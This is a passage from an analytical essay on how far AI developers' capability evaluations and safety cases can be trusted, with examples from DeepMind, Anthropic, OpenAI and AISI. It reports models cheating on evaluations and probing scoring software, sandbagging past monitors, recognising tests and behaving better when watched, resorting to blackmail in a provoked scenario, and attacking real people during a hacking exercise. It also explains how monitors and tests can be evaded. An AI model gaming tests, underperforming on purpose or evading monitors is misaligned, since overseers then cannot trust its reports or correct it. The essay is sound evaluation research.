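DeepMind could also object that both failures were accidents, while its argument concerned deliberate sabotage, where the employee has bad intentions to hide. But a saboteur could make a change that looks exactly like an honest mistake. Companies install thousands of updates without disaster, and a saboteur could choose the one that would do the most damage. CrowdStrike therefore makes "top human-level" stealth look like too high a requirement, though it doesn't show that a scheming model would need no stealth at all.

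A model's surroundings can also supply what it lacks. If an engineer pastes a map of the company's network into the prompt and gives the model an administrator's password, it doesn't need the situational awareness to find them. DeepMind had listed several related doubts about its own case. Models can act faster than people, may have more opportunities to do harm, and may write more code than anyone can review. Companies may also be tempted to supervise them less. DeepMind still expected its case to hold for the near future, but didn't estimate the remaining risk.

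The published review includes no reply from DeepMind, which had a chance to comment on a draft. Before the work began, though, DeepMind's Mary Phuong clarified the company's main claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers had thought this too broad for an argument about scheming, but they came to understand that DeepMind had worded it broadly on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the case depends on oversight as well as the model's capabilities, and it would fail in a company with weaker oversight even if every test score were correct.

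### What the sixteen tests measured

DeepMind had to test for scheming with substitute tasks, some of them close to real scheming, because waiting for a model to sabotage a company isn't a practical test. In one stealth test, the model had to find a chance to subvert its task, alter or delete the evidence, and avoid detection until it was finished. In another, it had to word prohibited content so that an automated monitor wouldn't catch it. A model with excellent, general stealth should do well on both. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not, and the reviewers accepted this as meaningful evidence.

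The reviewers found the other three stealth tests much less useful. One required a long plan for breaking rules, and a model could fail it just by being bad at planning. On closer analysis, they judged the last two to be weak evidence *against* DeepMind's conclusion. One of these measured whether a model could sway people's decisions without their noticing, and models succeeded 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers thought this showed persuasiveness more than stealth, but persuasiveness is not reassuring in a model that might sabotage decisions.

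The awareness tests overlapped even more. In nine of the eleven, the model had to realize that it couldn't finish its task without changing a configuration file. In the other two, it had to repair a broken tool or get information out of logs. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Nine versions of one test can reveal a lot about the skill they share, but nothing about other skills.

A model could also fail these tests for other reasons. It might understand its situation but lack the persistence to find the file or choose to leave it alone. Most of the tests covered a single session, while a model in real use may collect information over weeks through its memory, its tools and the documents people give it. The reviewers decided that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably do the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked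 the stealth or awareness that would matter in real use.

One remedy is to check that a substitute task predicts performance on other tasks before relying on it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest measuring how similar tasks are and requiring a substitute to explain, for example, more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. That threshold is a sensible minimum for research but low for a rule-out. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, so if a model scored two standard deviations below average on the substitute, its expected score on the related task would be only one below average. Some models would do much better than that, and evaluators need to identify those models before ruling out a capability.

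### Effort and the pass mark

Developers are well placed to bring out a model's best performance because they can test versions without safety training, retrain the model for the task, and get help from the people who built it. But they can't easily tell when they have done enough.

In Anthropic's 2025 tests of AI research skill, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 on a set of research tasks, below the 0.440 of its less capable predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic suspected this was partly because it had tuned the prompts and setup mainly for the older model. Its threshold for ruling out the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job was 0.6, which is 0.245 above Claude Opus 4's score. That gap is nearly three times the difference between the two models, so Claude Opus 4 may well have stayed below the threshold with a better setup. But since the newer model was probably better at research,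 the setup may have lowered its score by more than the 0.085 between them.

This premise is especially weak in a scheming case. A model able to scheme would have a reason to hide that ability, and DeepMind acknowledged that models might deliberately underperform on its tests. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither ruled this out nor tried to prevent it.

Anthropic's evaluation also illustrates the best case for the fourth premise. Anthropic fixed the 0.6 threshold before testing, reasoning that a model that couldn't do most of the tasks wouldn't meet expectations for a junior researcher. It admitted that the line between a weak and a strong performance was subjective. DeepMind called its own thresholds somewhat arbitrary and warned readers to treat its human comparison scores cautiously, because few people had taken the tests and their results varied a lot.

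Fixing a threshold in advance stops a developer from moving it after seeing the score, but doesn't show that the threshold is right. Human scores could help check that. If 20 working researchers took Anthropic's tests and the lowest scored 0.7, a threshold of 0.6 would be fairly convincing. If several scored 0.5, a model below 0.6 might still be able to do the job.

The reviewers also doubted that any threshold on tests like these could be enough for the most dangerous systems. Safety engineers often require failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which would take about three billion clean trials to show by testing alone. Other industries supplement testing with what engineers know about the design, but nobody yet understands the inside of a large AI model in that way. A developer may reasonably answer that one in a billion is the wrong target for an office assistant, but it then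 has to propose and defend another.

### How long the conclusion lasts

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can retest or withdraw it at any time. DeepMind extended its case only as far as Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors, within about four months.

The objection is that DeepMind was developing its models in ways that would make the case obsolete. The case relied on the models lacking certain abilities, and the company had commercial reasons to improve some of them. Situational awareness makes a model a better agent. Deception draws on an understanding of what other people know and want, which also makes a model better at conversation. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to specify in advance what a model would have to do for the case to no longer hold.

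In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. It said research in this area was too new to tie the results to an explicit rule for accepting risk. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes later experiments, in which Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios. Gemini 3 models did noticeably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models. These experiments measured what the models tended to do, rather than the most they could do. As that tendency grows, the case that the models are safe relies more on the claim that they couldn't succeed.

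Google's framework now allows a different argument. The company may accept the risk from a model that reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness if it judges the model very unlikely to have the necessary inclinations, even though the model may have the ability. Google warned in October 2026 that Gemini 4 Argon might be approaching that level. The warning came 17 months after DeepMind published the case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that case had covered only four months.

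### Relaxing the premises for an early warning

A test can give useful warning even if it can't support a rule-out. A kitchen thermometer that always reads ten degrees low will still show that the oil is getting hotter, but a cook who doesn't know about the error can't rely on it to judge that the oil is safe. The table shows how far each premise can be relaxed.

| Premise | For a rule-out | For an early warning |
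|---|---|---|
| The harm requires the ability | There is no practical route to the harm without it | The ability appears before the danger does |
| The test measures the ability | A model that fails the test would fail at the real task | Scores rise as the ability grows |
| Testers got the best performance | They did about as well as anyone with access to the model could | Any shortfall is steady enough for the safety buffer to cover |
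| The threshold is justified | Models below it are very unlikely to be dangerous | It is low enough to give time to act |
| The conclusion lasts | For as long as the decision stands | Until the next test |

A low score on DeepMind's nine configuration-file tests is poor evidence that a model lacks situational awareness. But if one model changed the file in two of the nine tests and its successor did so in eight, DeepMind would have a good reason to investigate, even if nobody could say exactly which ability had improved.

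An early warning also needs premises that a rule-out for a finished model doesn't. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list three main assumptions behind tests of existing models and seven behind forecasts about future ones. A safety buffer depends on the additional assumptions, which include a large enough gap between the warning sign and the danger, a record of everything that makes models improve, and accurate forecasts. They think developers could probably keep such a record, but that nobody can yet justify assuming the gap exists.

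The relaxed premises are enough only for acting on an alarm. Continuing because no alarm has gone off is a short-term rule-out, so it needs the stricter premises.

### What defenders can still claim

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, company employees and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The consensus they published in July was that current tests are, in general, not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. The contributors included people on both sides of the argument, among them Phuong, the first author of DeepMind's safety case, and Henry Papadatos, who helped conceive the external review. They did not necessarily all endorse every sentence.

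Defenders of the argument can point out that "in general" and "not yet" allow for exceptions. A model that can't write a working ten-line program almost certainly can't break into a bank's computer systems. As with Claude 3 Opus, a wide enough gap between what the model can do and the dangerous capability makes up for flaws in the testing. That gap shrinks as models improve, which is also when developers most want to use the argument.

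The argument is stronger for misuse by amateurs. Barnett and Thiergart, two of its sharper critics, accept that testers could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model if they were better than attackers at finding what it can do. Testers probably could be better than amateurs, because a developer can remove a model's safety training and retrain it to be as dangerous as possible, while an amateur has to work through a monitored service. Testers lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights, and they may never have had it over a government.

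There is no similar standard for a model acting on its own, because testers would have to find everything the model could find. DeepMind chose this harder kind of case, but its results still support narrower claims. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably hide the traces of its actions in the tests, which could be useful to the people who design its monitoring.

Inability can also be one part of a larger argument. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) made three main claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable on highly complex tasks, it was weak at complex deception, and it had no consistent dangerous goals. Anthropic warned that it was not highly confident its tests had brought out the model's full ability to deceive. This would have badly damaged an argument that relied only on weak deception, but here the claim about goals and the company's monitoring could still provide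 some support.

Barrett and Bloomfield took a similar approach with four other colleagues in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). They imagined a robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people. They used DeepMind's safety case as a possible component of the company's own safety case and developed a separate argument about how people would oversee the code. They concluded that customers would benefit from such components, but that developers don't currently provide them.

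Combining arguments helps less if one fault could defeat them all. A model good enough at deception could hide its abilities from testers, conceal its goals and get past monitors. In its report, Anthropic considers whether deception could have significantly distorted the evidence for each of its three claims.

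## Elicitation and deliberate underperformance

Concluding from a low score that a model lacks a capability assumes that testers brought out its best performance. A deceptive model could underperform deliberately, but a bad prompt or a small budget could also lower the score, and the best-documented errors have ordinary causes like these.

Most elicitation errors make a score too low. A model can fail a task it is able to do because it had no calculator, ran out of time or put the right answer in the wrong format, but it will rarely complete a hard task it can't do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI hacking tools, therefore treats a developer's score as a lower bound, as Barnett and Thiergart do.

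### Scores that are too high

A model can sometimes score higher than its ability warrants. If a test's answers have leaked onto the internet, the model may have memorized them in training. Test tasks may also resemble the exercises that developers train models on, and *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives this as a reason test scores can overstate what models do in messier real work.

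Sometimes a challenge has a shortcut that its designers missed. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, found one in several challenges from a hacking test. With 20 attempts at each challenge, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 out of 1 before they removed the shortcut and 0.55 after.

Models also cheat on evaluations. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked had tried to cheat on some of the institute's hacking exercises, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the scoring software. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing a score, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated their results. But according to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

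Cheating can hide a model's ability as well as fake it. A model that finds the answer key has no need to finish the exercise, so testers don't learn whether it could have. They may overstate its ability if they count the run as a success, or understate it if they count the run as a failure.

A single result can overstate a model's ability in some ways and understate it in others. In December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, and that no human defenders were watching. But AISI thought that better tools, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could have improved the results.

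An inflated score usually leads to too much caution. It may set off a false alarm or stop a developer from clearing a harmless model. But it can hide a risk when a developer argues that a new model is safe because it scores no higher than an old one already judged safe. If the old model got its score by cheating, the new one could be considerably more capable and still pass.

### The same model with a different score

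In 2024, Meta tested whether language models could exploit buffer overflows, a programming fault in which input that is too long spills into neighboring memory. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05. Meta concluded that models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defense.

Meta's test showed each model an entire program and asked for the input that would exploit it, with no room to reason or try anything out. Glazunov and Brand gave GPT-4 Turbo a debugger, a way to run code and room to reason. It scored 0.71 with one attempt at each challenge and 1.00 with ten. Ten attempts with Meta's original prompt scored only 0.12, so most of the gain came from the tools and the room to reason.

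Small details of a prompt also mattered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with the new tools and 20 attempts. When the researchers added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability, its score rose to as much as 0.72.

Despite the higher scores, Glazunov and Brand thought models needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work, so the scores didn't show that Meta was wrong about the danger. But Meta had based its conclusion on scores that were far too low, and it would have reached the same conclusion about a more dangerous model that failed for the same reasons.

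Stein-Perlman (2025) collects two later cases in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Anthropic measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) at 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks, while METR had earlier measured the same model at 0.51 on the same tasks. Anthropic noted that the scores weren't directly comparable. Anthropic scored its next model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24, so the gap between the two testers' scores for the same model was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites a similar 2024 finding by METR on some agent tasks.

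In the other case, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts, with no new tools, and got about 0.72.

### Gaps that grow with the budget

All those models are now obsolete, and testers have learned to give models tools and room to reason. In 2026, a large measured gap came from how much computing power testers let a model use while it worked. They usually limit this by capping the number of tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes.

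In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when the token cap rose from 10 million to 50 million. At the higher cap, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker could easily afford that, but testers who need to run many tasks repeatedly pay much more.

Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about five points per doubling, so 100 million tokens would bring it to around 35%. A developer that stopped at 2 million would not know that the model was near a threshold of 30%.

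A later AISI study, *More compute, more capability*, explains why small token budgets are especially misleading about difficult tasks. The longer a task takes a skilled person, the more tokens a model needs for it, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that one simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. When the cap was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

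More tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. METR's results suggest that more tokens may also stop helping on some software tasks.

A flat curve doesn't necessarily mean a model has reached its limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the test's rules may keep a model from using the extra budget. AISI gave its models a tool for condensing their earlier work so they could keep track of a long task. Without such a tool, a model might spend the last 40 million tokens repeating things it had already tried, and testers would conclude the tokens were useless.

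### What a shortfall does to each reading

For an early warning, the safety buffer can absorb even a large shortfall, provided that testers know its size and it stays the same.

AISI's results suggest that the elicitation gap grows, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. Among models released over the past year, progress on hacking tasks was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. At that ratio, a developer whose small tests showed ability doubling every five months should have been planning for it to double every three. A larger buffer can make up for this, but it lowers the yellow line. Replacing the twofold gap in the earlier example with the sevenfold gap AISI found would lower the line from 5.7 hours to 1.6, and running the larger test would probably be a better use of money.

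A rule-out needs an upper bound on the shortfall, because the conclusion has to hold against the most capable person who will have access to the model. If developers had to allow for a repeat of the twentyfold gap in Meta's test, they could rule out a 50% success rate only for models that scored below 2.5%. A careful developer can fairly reply that its testers do much better than Meta's did in 2024, but it then has to say how much better and show why.

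An evaluator can get some evidence that a low score reflects the model's limits by raising the budget until the score stops rising, and by asking an outside team to beat the result. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget at which a low score is informative by checking whether more tokens still bring harder tasks within reach. Neither check covers tools that don't exist yet, or an attack that costs $10,000 today and may cost $100 in two years. This matters most when weights are published, which is why *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends thorough elicitation before any such release.

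### One success in ten attempts

Anthropic counted a task as passed if Claude 3 Opus succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate "can likely be easily improved to achieve a much higher success rate". This threshold suits early warning, because a model often succeeds once by luck well before it succeeds reliably.

The rule affects a clearance differently. Suppose a dangerous model succeeds in 20% of attempts at a task, while a harmless model passes 2% of the time by luck or through a scoring error. If the attempts are independent, the number of attempts changes the results as follows.

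| | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the dangerous model passes | 20% | 89% |
| Chance that the harmless model passes | 2% | 18% |
| A pass multiplies the odds of danger by | 10 | 4.9 |
| A clean result divides the odds of danger by | 1.2 | 7.6 |

If a model gets one attempt at a task and fails, the result is almost no evidence that it lacks the capability. Failing all ten of ten attempts is fairly good evidence, though it doesn't rule out success for an attacker who can try a hundred times. Counting the best of several attempts therefore makes a rule-out more reliable, although a success then shows less than a success on a single attempt. A developer that wants to clear its model has an incentive to allow only one. Stein-Perlman complains that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models only one attempt at AI research tasks, although Anthropic had earlier planned on ten.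 In real research, people can often run a model several times and keep the best result.

Repeated attempts can also reward guessing. When Glazunov and Brand gave GPT-4 Turbo 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt, its score rose from 0.02 to 0.20. Every success was partial credit for an input of about the right length, and GPT-4 Turbo's answers varied more in length than Gemini's. Testers who count the best of many attempts should therefore read the successful ones. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* argues that a few closely watched attempts may be enough to find the most a model can do. Staff can step in when a model gets stuck on something irrelevant, such as a broken server or a CAPTCHA, which they couldn't do across hundreds of tasks.

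### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test. Models can do it when told to. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its Astra model could underperform on request without being caught, even by monitors built to look for sandbagging. By the end of 2025, AISI had found no evidence that models sandbag unprompted, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI's trends report by the law firm CMS.

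A weak prompt holds back a model by accident, and a better prompt usually fixes it. A sandbagging model would underperform deliberately, and might do so by a wider margin as it became more capable. If three successive models break into 4, 9 and 15 of the 40 simulated networks, and a fourth could break into 30 but deliberately stops at 15, its developer would conclude that progress had stalled. No safety buffer would help, because the model could keep its score below the yellow line however far below the danger level the developer had set that line.

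Early-warning and rule-out readings therefore both fail if a model sandbags well. However, developers also have evidence from outside the test. If a model repairs difficult security faults for customers every day but can't find an easy one in an evaluation, either the evaluation is flawed or the model didn't try hard enough. This check is less useful for biological weapons, since developers try to prevent their customers from working on them.

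### Models that recognize a test

A model that underperforms only on tests has to be able to recognize them. That ability also affects alignment assessments, which examine how a model behaves when it has a chance to do something its developer wouldn't want.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives the same figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

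A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines an Anthropic measure that comes closer to capturing belief and action. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema credits Anthropic with measuring this and admitting that it lowers the company's confidence, but complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

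In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% after peralice added a line telling it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Taken at face value, the result means that a developer would underestimate cheating by a factor of about five if its model detected that it was being tested.

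OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a difference in the opposite direction. Models that often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The company was surprised, and suggests that what a model thinks a test is meant to check may explain part of the gap. A developer can't correct for a model's recognition of tests without knowing whether it makes the model look better or worse.

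More realistic tests may help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The models did little better than chance at telling these runs from real use. But all four are much older than Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI warns that a setting that looks real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

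### How far to trust an alignment assessment

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it called the model its most aligned yet. A month later, Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that the tests behind this statement were less reliable than they looked. Sonnet 4.5 was far more likely than its predecessor to remark that it was being tested, and recognizing tests seemed to make it behave better. Its improved scores might partly reflect a greater ability to recognize tests. Anthropic had found that the model misbehaved more in some cases when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognizing a test. Pan and Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had caused the problem by training the model on situations too similar to the tests.

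If they are right, a developer can improve its model's scores without improving the model, and more training of the same kind would make the scores even less informative.

OpenAI agrees that it can overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave if the model recognizes that it is being tested. It argues that the scores are still useful for comparing models, because the models that did better in its tests also tended to do better in real use. It also says it bases decisions on much more than test scores, including what it observes during training, in its own staff's use of the models and in deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior.

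That is a good defense of an early-warning reading, which only needs to detect when a new model is worse than the last, but a much weaker defense of a rule-out reading. A developer may know that its new model misbehaves half as often as the old one and still not know whether that means once in a thousand tasks or once in a million. The other evidence OpenAI lists could help estimate the actual rate, but some of it has the same weakness, because a model may also recognize that a simulation built from real conversations is a test.

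Other critics think that researchers make too much of bad behavior in tests. As Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports, AISI researchers complained in July 2025 that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated claims. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers kept closing off a model's other options until it resorted to blackmail. Greenblatt objected that the criticism didn't apply to all such work, and AISI had praised the controls in a paper he led. The complaint is compatible with Redwood's. A scenario built to provoke blackmail shows that a model can do it, but not how often it would. If a model behaves well in a scenario it recognized as a test, that doesn't show whether it can blackmail or how often it would.

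Bad behavior still counts when the model thinks it is in a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

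## When a developer cannot rule a capability out

Poor elicitation and sandbagging make low scores hard to trust. Higher scores can also be inconclusive. Once a model does well on the tests a developer used to show that a capability was absent, the developer loses its argument for safety, but the scores don't yet prove that the model has the capability or is dangerous. This uncertainty can last for months.

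The gap between failing to rule a capability out and showing that a model has it comes from how developers design their tests. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic divides its evaluations into two types. A model that fails a rule-out test almost certainly lacks the capability, but passing proves little. A rule-in test requires consistent success on realistic tasks and usually involves a human uplift trial, which makes it much harder to run. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, so a model could pass nearly all of them before anyone had finished a test that could show it was dangerous. For one pair of long tasks, Anthropic decided that a score below 50% would rule the capability out, a score above 80% would rule it in, and anything between would call for more evaluation.

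### Not ruled out, probably present, treated as present

People often confuse three statements about a model when a capability has been neither ruled out nor confirmed. "Not ruled out" means the evidence doesn't meet the developer's standard for showing that the capability is absent. "Probably present" means the model is more likely than not to have the capability. "Treated as present" means only that the developer acts as if the model has it.

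Suppose a developer estimates a 15% chance that its model has a capability. It adds safeguards whenever that chance is above 1%, because missing a danger would be far worse than taking an unnecessary precaution. The developer hasn't ruled the capability out and treats it as present, even though the model probably doesn't have it.

Whether a capability is "not ruled out" also depends on how strict the developer is. One company may rule a capability out only when the chance that its model has it is below 1%, while another accepts anything below 10%. If each has a model with a 5% chance, the strict company will make the alarming announcement that it can't rule the capability out, and the lenient one will announce that it has. Outsiders who compare the two announcements could easily conclude that the strict company built the more dangerous model.

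### The Claude Opus 4 decision

Anthropic started preparing for this situation before it had tested Claude Opus 4. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the biological and chemical weapons threshold to need only the ASL-2 safeguards, but it had improved on substitute tasks. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic then decided to put the stricter ASL-3 protections on its next top model even if it hadn't established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready in advance and expected to need time to fix their faults. The trend in Sonnet 3.7's scores had served as an early warning, so the safeguards were nearly ready when Anthropic could not rule the capability out in Claude Opus 4.

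The best-known result came from an uplift trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The average score was 25% with only the internet, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. It reported uplifts of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

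Opus 4 was therefore under the limit, but Anthropic still declined to rule the capability out because the result was too close. That was sensible with groups this small. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's ratio would have been about 2.9.

The trial also had little power to show that the capability was present. Anthropic's analysis associated a significant additional risk with an uplift of five times or more. But even if everyone with the model had written a perfect plan, their average would have been only four times the 25% averaged by people without it. Every participant also made at least one critical error, which was evidence against the capability.

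Other tests were just as mixed.

| Test | Result that would support a rule-out | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the planning trial | 2.8 times or less | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First long virology task | Below 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second long virology task | Below 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 26 of 33 or fewer | 17 | 17 |

If Anthropic had applied these limits mechanically, it would have reached the same verdict on both models, with each below the line on two tests and not ruled out on the other two. On one of the long tasks, Opus 4 even passed the 0.80 mark for ruling the capability in, but Anthropic did not conclude from this that the capability was present.

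Anthropic judged the evidence as a whole, and the experts' opinions seem to have heavily influenced its decision. Deloitte's specialists thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though it still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action".

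### Why Sonnet 4 got the lower level

Anthropic left Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Deloitte's specialists found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already cleared, and clearly less capable than Opus 4. Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70 was also close to Sonnet 3.7's 1.53 under Deloitte's updated grading.

The decision was probably right, but the evidence had gaps. People in the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one. Both of Sonnet 4's scores on the long tasks were in the range that called for more evaluation, though the company could reasonably count the trial and the expert review as that evaluation. Still, the activation report states that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the thresholds of concern, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.64 on a test where only a result below 0.50 would have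 ruled the capability out.

### The level above

Before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to show that the model did not need ASL-4. The ASL-4 threshold for weapons was substantial help to moderately resourced state programs, rather than to people with basic technical training.

This rule-out had more room for error. On four of six computational biology tasks, every model Anthropic tested scored clearly below the rule-out mark. On the other two, a good share of the answers scored above it, but Anthropic found that models could do well on some tasks by looking up published results instead of working them out. An outside expert who spent two days with the model thought it was unlikely to give specialists a worrying amount of help, and found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7.

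Anthropic gave less weight to a test of creative biology, on which Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41. The test had no clear pass mark, so Anthropic could only compare each model with the one before. It warned that models can gradually cross a threshold without such comparisons revealing it.

Under a precautionary rule of this kind, a developer still has to rule out a capability, but at the next level up. Anthropic could treat Opus 4 as having the ASL-3 capability because it knew which safeguards that required and was confident they would be enough. If it had also been unable to rule out ASL-4, it would have needed safeguards it had not yet fully defined.

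Anthropic's ASL-3 measures included separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of weapons-related content, and more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's secure systems, which makes it harder to copy files as large as the weights unnoticed. Anthropic said in its announcement that its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard even when it was not sure a model needed it. The measures were officially temporary, but Anthropic has since committed to keeping them or something stronger.

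### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks. OpenAI defines a model as "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the system card, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent this rating while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition.

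The scores alone would not have required this decision. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on one set of virology questions. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any other model tested but below the median scientist's 42%. It improved on tasks that required searching many sources. On ten very hard questions of this kind chosen by SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, the agent answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. Seven experts who tried the agent judged that it could substantially help people with some laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set such people back by months.

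OpenAI based its decision on the trend. Its earlier models were already close to the High threshold, and it argued that a series of small improvements could push a model over it even if no single one looked important. This is a good argument. If each of five models is 15% better than the last, no release looks like a large jump, but the fifth is twice as capable as the model the series started from. A fixed limit also guards against this if the developer compares every model with the limit, not only with its predecessor.

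Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in a public post quoted by Fortune (2025) that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", although the company couldn't say for sure that the model enabled a novice to do severe harm. OpenAI used almost the same wording when it rated GPT-5's reasoning model High. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended the approach to other developers.

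A developer can also treat a capability as present in some respects but not others, and a precautionary rating protects people only to the extent that the developer carries out all the measures it requires. Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating requires security controls as well as safeguards against misuse. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the release, complained that OpenAI hadn't said whether those controls were in place, and that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly have checked.

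### Decisions in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra. Critical is the level above High. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests run over the previous few days and experts' assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) covered the announcement on August 10.

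OpenAI explained before the release that a model can meet the Critical threshold in either of two ways. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

On September 3, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model meets the Critical threshold and that the company had significantly strengthened its protections. OpenAI had moved from being unable to rule the capability out to reporting that it was present in about a month, while Anthropic still had no clear answer about biology nine months after releasing Opus 4.

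How long a developer can neither confirm a capability nor rule it out probably depends largely on the type of danger. Testers can ask a model to find a flaw in real software and then run its attack on a copy of that software, and a success shows that the model can do that task. For biological weapons, even a harmless substitute for the real task can take months in a laboratory. The period of uncertainty is therefore likely to be short for hacking and long for biology.

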